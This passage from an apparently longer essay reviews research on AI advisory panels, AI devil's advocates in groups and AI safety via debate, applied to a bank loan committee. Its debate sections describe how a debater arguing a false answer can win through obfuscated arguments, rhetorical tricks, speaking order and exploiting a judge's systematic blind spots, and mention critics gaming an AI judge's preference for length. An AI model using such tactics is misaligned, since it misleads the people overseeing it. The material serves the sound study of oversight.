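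Manivannan tested the link-following software on 600 computer-generated maps. It found exactly the right set of affected items every time, while inspecting an average of 14.6% of the items. These maps had no missing links, but a map of a real discussion would. When he deleted a tenth of the links at random, the software found 90.6% of the affected items, but it found the full set in only 60.4% of cases. A bank that relied on an incomplete map could therefore keep a conclusion that no longer had a basis.

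In a small pilot, AI specialists running on GPT-5.6 Terra worked on 12 invented business decisions. The selective method produced a valid new decision in six cases and abstained in the other six. It had identified the right items to update, but the model writing the decision had not received enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria to complete it. Manivannan has since specified what the model should receive, but hasn't tested the correction.

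A single model reached a valid decision in all 36 of its runs, and so did a panel that started again after every change. The decisions were evidently too easy to show whether a panel helps. The selective method recalled only 11% fewer specialists. Neither test had human participants, and a program supplied the changes that a person would make. The experiments therefore did not test whether people can steer such a panel well or would make better decisions with it. Manivannan plans a study with people, which will mainly measure whether they understand what changed and why.

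### Signs that a panel has gone wrong

Users can spot some failures without knowing the right answer if the system saves each model's first answer. The simplest warning sign is quick convergence. Five independent models that are each right 70% of the time will all give the same first answer on only 17% of applications. If they agree on nearly every application after one round of discussion, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. A committee that treats the final votes as independent would expect a unanimous answer to be right 99% of the time, but if the models agreed by copying each other without favoring right or wrong answers, it is right only 70% of the time.

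Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to other models' arguments. Qian cites work by Hao and colleagues (2026), who compared models that reconsidered alone, models that saw only the other models' positions and models that saw the full reasoning. The bank could run the same comparison on a sample of applications. If models change their answers as often after seeing only a "yes" as after seeing the reasons for it, they are probably conforming to the group.

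A minority answer that disappears is another warning sign. When those five independent models split, the minority is right 19% of the time, so a committee that never sees minority answers misses a useful signal to recheck the case. It should find out why the dissenting model changed its answer. "The applicant's tax return contradicts the income on the form" is a good reason to switch, and the committee can verify it, while "Most of my colleagues recommend approval" adds no new information about the applicant.

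The final summary can hide disagreements the models never resolved. Suppose two models recommend approving a loan, two recommend refusing it because of missed payments, and the chair writes "approve with appropriate caution". No advisor proposed that, and the summary leaves out the missed payments. The committee should ask for a table showing each model's first answer, last answer and reason for any change, and read it before the summary.

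## Putting a devil's advocate into a group

When everyone in a group agrees from the start, a devil's advocate can introduce disagreement. Researchers have studied assigned dissent in human groups for more than fifty years. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad counts 52 studies since a famous one in 1969. Experiments that give the role to an AI are much more recent.

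### Devil's advocates in human groups

Much of the early research compared three ways of planning a business strategy. With *consensus*, the group talks until it agrees. With *devil's advocacy*, a critic attacks the group's plan. With *dialectical inquiry*, the critic also proposes a rival plan and the group debates the two.

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decisions*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared consensus with two methods that used a critic. Groups using either of the critic methods made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision.

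Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to explain the advantage. Groups with a critic produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average when working alone, while consensus groups didn't. This is a fairly low standard, since a group could meet it by adopting its best member's plan.

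It is less clear which kind of critic works better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in 25 groups (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*), and their devil's advocacy groups also took longer to produce a plan. Having a critic probably matters more than whether the critic brings a rival plan. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary in which Schwenk similarly concluded that individuals made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate than without one.

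### Sincere and assigned dissent

An assigned critic may be better than none but still a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this in two experiments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of both.

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the others came from a script. In some groups, all the others agreed with the participant. In the rest, one argued for a much larger sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

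Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the position they already held. Hearing the devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

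The second experiment is in Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed scripted objections. In one condition the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

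Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did equally badly. One of them held the same view as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, and the group knew that she meant them. She differed only in that someone had asked her to play the role.

Neither experiment measured whether people decided correctly, since there is no right sum for pain and suffering and a longer list of solutions may not contain a better one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) came a little closer to a real decision by studying what information groups look for. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy.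 Groups that agree tend to look for information that supports their choice, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

A later experiment, reported in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, used a task with a right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. No member could identify the best candidate without the facts the others held. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did better, even when no member had initially picked the right one.

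Role-played dissent may be weaker for several reasons. People may argue less well for something they don't believe, though the quality of the arguments can't explain Nemeth's results, because the accomplices all used the same script. The account in Spirituality & Health suggests that listeners treat a role-player differently because they know they can't change the role-player's mind. A sincere dissenter also shows courage by disagreeing with everyone else, which makes the others wonder whether they are wrong.

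Discounting an assigned objection is partly rational. Suppose the bank's model, which is right 75% of the time, recommends a loan. If an equally accurate colleague who judged the file independently objects, the chance that the model is right falls from 75% to 50%. An advocate assigned to object would have objected whatever was in the file, so her objection leaves the chance at 75% until the committee hears her reasons. This reasoning can't explain why people also discounted the devil's advocate who believed her position, because they knew she believed it.

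The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and sincere dissent. It dropped the traditional devil's advocate in 1983, when it simplified the process of making saints. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited objections from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had publicly called her a fraud. The Church heard his argument and judged it irrelevant.

### Why give the role to an AI

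A person who keeps objecting may damage their standing in the group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite earlier research in which people playing devil's advocate felt that their place in the group was threatened. An AI doesn't face this risk because it has no such place to lose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues also hoped that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" and avoid the half-hearted arguments of human role-players.

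I don't think "genuine" is the right word for an AI told to oppose whatever the group or another AI says, because it is no more sincere than a person with the same instructions. It may well argue more fluently, and it spares people an unpleasant job. But if listeners discount objections because someone assigned them, they should discount the AI's too.

Chiang and colleagues also had a reason to think that groups need help with AI advice in particular. In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, they found that groups followed an AI's recommendations more than individuals did, which increased over-reliance. They suggest that some members treat the recommendation as a starting point while others go along to avoid conflict. In the older research on advice that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, people in groups used advice less.

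Voting alone could produce some of this over-reliance. Suppose each of three people would follow 60% of a model's wrong recommendations and 90% of its right ones, and they decide independently. Their majority follows 64.8% of the wrong ones and 97.2% of the right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the group makes 81.7 correct decisions per 100, compared with 77.5 for one person, even though it follows more of the wrong recommendations. The 2023 finding therefore doesn't by itself show that groups decide worse, but it suggests that groups are a good place to try an advocate that questions the AI.

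### An AI advocate in 120 groups

The 2024 experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups. They predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, using real cases with known outcomes. For each case, the procedure was as follows:

1. Each member read a short profile of the defendant and made a prediction alone.
2. The group saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case by text chat.
3. Each member made a final prediction, and the majority decided. Members earned a bonus of $0.40 if the group was right.

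Groups started with three members, although some people dropped out and left a group of two. Each group judged eight cases.

Chiang and colleagues deliberately gave the groups a biased AI by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult crimes from its training data. The AI was right on 66% of test cases overall but only 48% of cases involving the excluded type of defendant. Participants first practised alone on eight cases, none involving such defendants, and saw the AI get six right. In the group stage, a quarter of the cases involved them and the AI was right only about 56% of the time, so the practice cases had made it look more accurate than it was.

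The advocate ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model. It challenged either the AI's recommendation or the view that most members held before the discussion. One version spoke only at the start, while the other replied to people as they talked. Another 24 groups had no advocate.

| | Speaks only at the start | Replies during the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the AI's recommendation | 28 groups | 28 groups |
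| Challenges the group's first majority | 23 groups | 17 groups |

The version that spoke only at the start posted three critical comments of fewer than 20 words each. The interactive version went through up to three steps whenever a participant sent a message:

1. It classified the message as analysis of the case, a question to the group, or neither. It replied only to analysis.
2. It checked whether the analysis supported the position it had to challenge. If not, it stayed silent.
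3. If so, it read the whole discussion so far and wrote one or two sentences questioning the participant's reasoning.

Under this rule, the advocate stayed silent when nobody defended its target. For example, an advocate aimed at the AI would not speak if every member argued against the AI's recommendation. If a member who sided with the AI was in the minority, the advocate could also end up supporting the group's first majority.

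### What the advocate changed

Of the four advocates, only the interactive one aimed at the AI raised accuracy significantly above that of groups without an advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues scored each group relative to the other groups that judged the same case, to adjust for easy and hard cases. For yes-or-no answers, a gain of this size is roughly five to seven percentage points, or about half a case out of eight.

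None of the advocates significantly changed how often groups followed wrong recommendations. The advocate that questioned the AI only at the start may have made groups follow right recommendations more often, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.062). Perhaps people checked the criticisms, found them poor, and trusted the AI more as a result.

The interactive advocate that challenged the AI helped mainly with the kinds of defendants included in the AI's training data. For defendants from the group missing from that data, where the AI was usually wrong, the advocate seemed to reduce over-reliance on the AI, but not reliably. Chiang and colleagues point out that they gave the advocate only the AI's predictions. If it had also been given information about which defendants were missing from the training data, it could have warned the group about the cases that mattered most.

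Groups with this advocate typed about 200 more words than groups without one. In the discussion logs, interactive advocates made some useful contributions, such as correcting misreadings. One reminded its group that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile. Advocates also sometimes invited particular members to speak, which is more a facilitator's job. But they repeated themselves, asked about facts that weren't in the profile, and replied so late that the conversation had moved on. Some groups made fun of the advocate or decided to ignore it.

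Participants with the most accurate advocate rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. This was significantly lower only than the 4.42 average in groups whose advocate questioned the AI at the start. The same participants rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.82 against 4.41) and less precise than people without an advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused some discord.

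This matches the 1986 strategy experiment, where the groups that talked until they agreed were happier but produced worse plans. A bank that asks its committee whether the advocate is helping might therefore switch off a useful one.

### Doubts about the accuracy result

The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.002 to 0.269 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as about 13 percentage points. A group produces only one decision per case, so the experiment had 120 units to compare across five conditions, rather than 350.

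Chiang and colleagues' results also have a *multiple comparisons* problem. They compared the accuracy of groups with each of four advocates to that of the control groups. If none of the advocates had any effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. They also tested two measures of reliance, which brings the total to twelve comparisons and raises the figure to 46%. These percentages are approximate because the comparisons share a control group and the measures overlap. Chiang and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons in their main analysis, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

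The results also don't show that the successful advocate was better than the others. Among groups with an advocate, those whose advocate challenged the AI were slightly more accurate than those whose advocate challenged the majority (p = 0.064). Interactivity made no significant difference to accuracy. Only 17 groups had the interactive advocate that challenged the majority, so even if it had produced the same gain of 0.135, the p-value would have been about 0.08. The results therefore don't rule out that challenging the majority works.

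Dropouts may also have affected the results. Chiang and colleagues analysed only groups that finished all the cases and didn't record why others left. If an irritating advocate drove away some of the less patient participants, the remaining groups may have been unusually good at using criticism.

The result is harder to apply today because the experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. A current model would probably repeat itself less and keep better track of the facts, which could make the advocate more useful but would also make it more convincing when it opposes a correct recommendation. The AI's recommendations were wrong in about 44% of the experiment's cases, so the advocate often had good grounds to object. The bank's model is wrong in only 25% of cases, so under the break-even rule for second opinions, over-reliance must fall further to offset each point of added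 under-reliance.

### Helping a junior member disagree

The participants in that experiment were anonymous strangers of equal rank. In most organisations, some people can reward or punish others, and a junior member may keep quiet even when she disagrees. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI devil's advocate makes it easier to disagree in such groups.

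The researchers recruited 48 people in South Korea and formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a 5,000 won bonus, a quarter of the full payment, although everyone got the full amount in the end. Each group used text chat to choose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to value stability and the junior to seek an ambitious result, so the junior usually started in the minority.

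Each group made one decision without AI and one with an advocate that ran on GPT-4o. After about every eight messages, the advocate summarised the majority's view and gently questioned it. A separate check compared each new comment with earlier ones to avoid repetition.

Juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors' ratings rose too. But *psychological safety*, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished for it, did not change significantly. The decisions had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether they improved. One senior reported finding the advocate a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignoring it.

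A more ambitious design lets the AI speak for the junior. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a junior sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewrites it and posts it to the group as its own view. If no message is waiting, the AI writes and posts its own counterargument. Because the AI objects either way, the seniors can't tell whether anyone in the group disagrees. With an anonymous suggestion box, they would know that someone did, and in a group of four they could probably guess who.

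*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI only wrote its own counterarguments. In the other half, it could also relay the junior's messages, and only the junior knew this. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and how much they typed.

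| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI relays messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, more marginalised and less able to influence the group, although it was meant to protect them. They typed more but didn't send more messages, and the difference in typing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors' ratings hardly changed. Across all conditions, about 80% of the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences.

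Interviews suggest an explanation. Juniors expected their ideas to be taken more seriously if the AI presented them, but the seniors dismissed them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When an idea went unanswered, the junior behind it could not easily defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Some juniors also found the relay tiring to use, because they had to follow the discussion, decide what to send and wait eight messages for the AI to speak.

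The relay made sincere dissent look assigned, because the seniors saw only an AI whose job was to object. In Nemeth's second experiment, giving a sincere dissenter the title of devil's advocate was enough to remove the benefit of her dissent, even though everyone knew what she believed. The seniors didn't even know that a real person held the view. The two situations differ in many ways, but the comparison helps explain why protecting dissenters well from blame might reduce their influence.

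Only 12 juniors used each AI system, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The hierarchy was also mild, since the seniors were strangers who controlled a small bonus. An employee who fears for her job might prefer to stay anonymous even if it gave her less influence.

The 2026 paper appears to include the 12 groups from 2025, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations that AI counterarguments help juniors. Both report an average safety rating of 4.08 with the same spread, matching outcome ratings, and several nearly identical interview comments. If the groups do overlap, the table's slight fall in safety with AI counterarguments, from 4.25 to 4.08, is misleading. The juniors who saw those counterarguments had started at 3.67 and rose a little, while those who got the relay had started at about 4.8 and fell much further than the table shows.

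### Setting up an AI advocate

Before it appoints an advocate, the loan committee should have members write down their decisions without discussion, to find out whether someone already disagrees. If three members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will disagree on 63% of applications. In those cases the person in the minority can give her reasons, and nobody has to play a role. If a junior member is unlikely to speak up, the chair could ask everyone for the best argument on each side, or collect reasons anonymously and present them as coming from a person.

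An AI advocate is more useful for the remaining cases, where everyone agrees. The committee has to choose whom the advocate should challenge. If members mostly follow the model, the advocate should question the model's recommendation. This option also has slightly better evidence behind it. If members reach their own view before they see any advice, the advocate could question that view. If the model is nearly always right, most objections would support the wrong answer, so the bank should limit them to large loans or doubtful cases.

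The advocate should wait until members have recorded their own judgements, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, but should probably speak before people have spent long defending a position. Neither research team compared early with late objections. Chiang and colleagues' rule of replying only when someone defends the target seems more sensible than speaking after a fixed number of messages, because a group that is already sceptical doesn't need another critic.

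People stop listening to a devil's advocate who speaks too often. Two or three objections, each based on a different fact in the file, are probably enough. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers*, Han and Martelaro (2026) limited their antagonistic AI to two rounds of four objections. Between rounds, users could mark objections as useful or not, set aside decisions they considered settled, and ask for more pressure on other decisions.

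They tested the AI on 45 design students who worked alone. Students who used it reconsidered more and made more improvements than students who only reviewed their own work, and so did students who followed written instructions for thinking through the same kinds of conflict. The AI group came up with more new ideas and discarded more than the group with written instructions. Since written instructions also helped, though, a bank could start with a one-page checklist of reasons why loans go bad and then see whether an AI adds anything.

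The committee should know that the advocate has been told to object. Disclosing this may weaken the objections, but hiding it would mislead people about how much they mean. A committee that mistook the advocate for an independent advisor might lower its confidence in a 75% accurate model to 50% just because the advocate objected as instructed. Likewise, if an AI sometimes relays a member's messages, everyone should know that it can, even if they don't know when it does. This would also tell senior members that any objection might come from a colleague. Whether it would make them take the AI's messages more seriously is untested.

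Finally, the group needs a way to end the discussion. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, members stopped once none of them had anything to add, even if the advocate was still raising objections. The loan committee could stop after writing a short reply to the strongest objection. If the reply requires a fact that nobody has, such as whether the applicant's main customer has renewed its contract, the committee should find out before it votes. Otherwise, it should switch the advocate off and decide.

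## Hearing two advisors argue opposite sides

A devil's advocate attacks an answer that the group or its AI model favours, and somebody else has to defend it. In a debate, each answer has its own advocate, and the decision-makers choose between them.

### Why the truth might win

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works poorly when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For such cases, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes the proposal as having two AI systems debate so that a human judge can select a good answer. The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater's best strategy for winning is to argue for the truth, and a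 judge can supervise debaters more capable than she is.

A judge who couldn't answer a question alone may still be able to settle a debate about it, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check. Suppose one model argues that a manufacturer can repay its loan because its revenue is growing. Its opponent replies that all the growth comes from one contract. The first model says the contract runs for three more years, and the opponent points to a clause that lets the customer cancel in June. The loan committee then only has to read the clause instead of analysing the whole business. The debater on the false side has to defend every step of its argument, because its opponent needs to find only one bad step to refute it.

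*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeats, with improvements, a simple image test from the 2018 paper. A weak judge has to classify an image after seeing only 4 of its 36 cells. Two agents defend different classifications and take turns choosing which cells to reveal. They can pick cells that favour their side but can't change what is in them.

Arguments in words are easier to distort, and the side defending a false answer can make its argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the faulty step. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate designed to prevent them. Debate may work less well as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025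 comparison of four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four rates fell as the supervised system became stronger.

### The procedure and its usual rival

Experiments differ in their details. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used the following steps:

1. The judge reads two statements, one true and one false, picks one and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.
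2. The researchers assign each statement to a debater. Both debaters are copies of the same model, and neither chooses its side.
3. The debaters write their arguments at the same time, seeing only the previous rounds. Each gets three turns of up to 100 words.
4. The judge reads the debate, chooses again and gives a new confidence score.

The researchers prepared two versions of each debate, with the arguments in opposite orders, so that neither statement always came first. They had the debaters write at the same time because earlier work suggested that a debater who can answer the other's latest argument has an advantage.

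Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday AI advice has the same structure, since a person typically questions a single model about the answer it has given. In consultancy, however, researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time.

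In earlier experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. According to Carro and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) also used hidden texts and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Part of the benefit in the first two studies therefore probably came from the evidence that debaters quoted. An opponent can also stop an advisor from hiding evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, which had no opposing advisor, many of the judges'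 errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant passages.

### Judges with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had firm views. Half of the 68 participants accepted mainstream scientific opinion on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants ran on GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite, and judges could question them over three rounds.

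| | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Most of this difference came from the mainstream judges, who did worse after consultancy. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges improved with both procedures, and the 4.7-point difference between their final scores was not significant. The 896 sessions are not fully independent evidence, because each person judged many claims.

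Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence.

### Judges without expertise

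Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. The debaters and consultants ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden texts to draw on. The human experiments had 507 judges, but the main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of them.

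Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing their answers in a chat. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Switched to right answer | Switched to wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a chat with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
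| Debate, before a chat with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

Only the change in the second row is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). But judges in that row started about ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but the sample of 172 people is too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

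Comparing how often judges switched answers is fairer. Debate corrected 35% of the judges who started out wrong and misled 11% of those who started out right. Consultancy corrected 41% and misled 44%. If the debate group had started at 51.3% and switched at the same rates, it would have finished at about 63%. Guessing can't explain the debate result either. If some of the 92 judges had guessed again, there would have been about 1.4 switches to the right answer for every switch to the wrong one. There were almost five.

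Even so, the 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Across the three debate rows, accuracy among 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 judges switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This gain of about ten points is a better summary and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The consultancy group became much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while the 92 debate judges' rose from 58 to 68, so a bank that chose between the two methods by asking its staff how sure they felt would have chosen consultancy.

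Another 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before reading the debate and 58.4% afterwards. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers to related questions, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% that judges reached on the debated question. But the result was not significantly better than chance, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to distinguish full transfer from no transfer.

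The highest human scores came from combining judges. The researchers took people who had read the same debate but never met, put them into 72 groups of three afterwards, and gave more weight to the votes of those who were more confident. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote got two fewer questions right out of 72. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, so the result is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts.

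### AI models as judges

A bank might want a cheaper AI model to read the debates and report the winner. Carro and colleagues tested AI models as judges, and the table shows how well six of them did when they used their own knowledge.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
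| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were significant. Most of these models could already answer correctly, so debate had little room to improve their answers but could introduce errors. The researchers also planted beliefs in the models to imitate people who start out wrong. Debate then helped some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4 tended to hold whichever belief it was given more strongly.

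Other work suggests that debate helps only if the judge can follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy for AI judges above a certain level of capability, on tasks in code, logic and mathematics. Rahman and colleagues found that after debate, AI judges with humanlike personas were more accurate (78.5%) than human judges (70.1%). A bank that wants an AI judge should test that model on old cases, with and without a debate.

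### A consultant who is wrong half the time

In both human experiments, debate beat an advisor who was right only half the time. Researchers who study supervision have reason to include such an advisor, since they want to know what happens when an AI system argues for something false, but a bank needs to know whether debate beats the advisor it already has.

Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants, which makes a rough estimate possible. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges ended up correct in 84% of sessions. When it argued for the wrong one, they ended up correct in 37%. In the terms used for the loan committee, under-reliance was 16% and over-reliance 63%. If judges kept these habits with a consultant who was right with probability $q$, their accuracy would be

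$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q)$$

| Consultant is right | Judges correct after consultancy | Judges correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

On these claims, one advisor who is right about 70% of the time would match the debate, and a better advisor would beat it. This estimate could be too high or too low. People who knew that an advisor was usually right would probably follow it more, including when it is wrong. The experiment also assigned wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike, whereas an advisor that gives its own honest opinion makes its mistakes on hard questions, where judges are less likely to catch them. Neither Rahman's team nor Carro's tested people with an advisor who was usually right, so this comparison still needs an experiment.

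### Equal time for the wrong answer

Debate gives a false answer as much time and as capable an advocate as a true one. This is sensible when nobody knows which answer is better, but it can hide useful information. The bank's model is right 75% of the time. If the committee replaced the model's recommendation with a debate between two copies of the model, each assigned a side, the committee would no longer know which answer the model would have given. If it picked the right side in 70% of debates, it would make five fewer correct decisions per 100 than if it had always followed the model.

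The committee could see the recommendation and the debate together. But suppose the model recommends a loan and the committee finds the case against it more convincing. If the two sources err independently, the model is right with probability

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} = 56\%$$

The committee should still follow the model unless the arguments in the debate alone would have made the committee more than 75% sure that the model is wrong. Few debates are likely to be that decisive. In Carro and colleagues' data, even judges who reported a confidence of 85 or more were right only 75% of the time.

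### Eloquence

If debaters can win with style, winning is weaker evidence that they are right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or heavy reliance on the first facts the judge had heard. They applied the tricks equally often to the true and false sides. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story, and received a bonus if they named the real culprit.

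The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four seemed to help by similar amounts, but the experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any one of them.

Real debates could be better or worse than this. The researchers tested only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the rewritten arguments. In a live debate, it could point out that the jargon meant nothing. On the other hand, these debaters used tricks because the researchers told them to, and they had no information about the person judging. A model trained on thousands of verdicts might find subtler methods.

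Judges who noticed the manipulation resisted it better. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side (only 30% of participants) chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories, two with the true side always first and two with it always second, so some of the gap could be because some stories were harder. The experiment also suggests that speaking first helps, whereas the earlier work that led Carro's team to choose simultaneous turns found that speaking second does. A bank can avoid the issue by showing the arguments in different orders to different members.

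Limiting the length of arguments is another partial remedy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI judge favored long answers, so the critic dominated early experiments by writing more. Word limits stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. A committee could keep arguments short by default and ask for more detail on specific points.

### Blind spots that debaters can exploit

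A judge who makes random mistakes is less of a problem than one who always makes the same mistake. Suppose the committee misjudges 10% of disputes. If the mistakes are random, a debater gains nothing by choosing one dispute over another. Suppose instead that all the mistakes concern seasonal businesses, because members mistake an ordinary winter dip in sales for decline. A debater arguing against a loan to a healthy ice-cream maker can then win every time by returning to the January figures.

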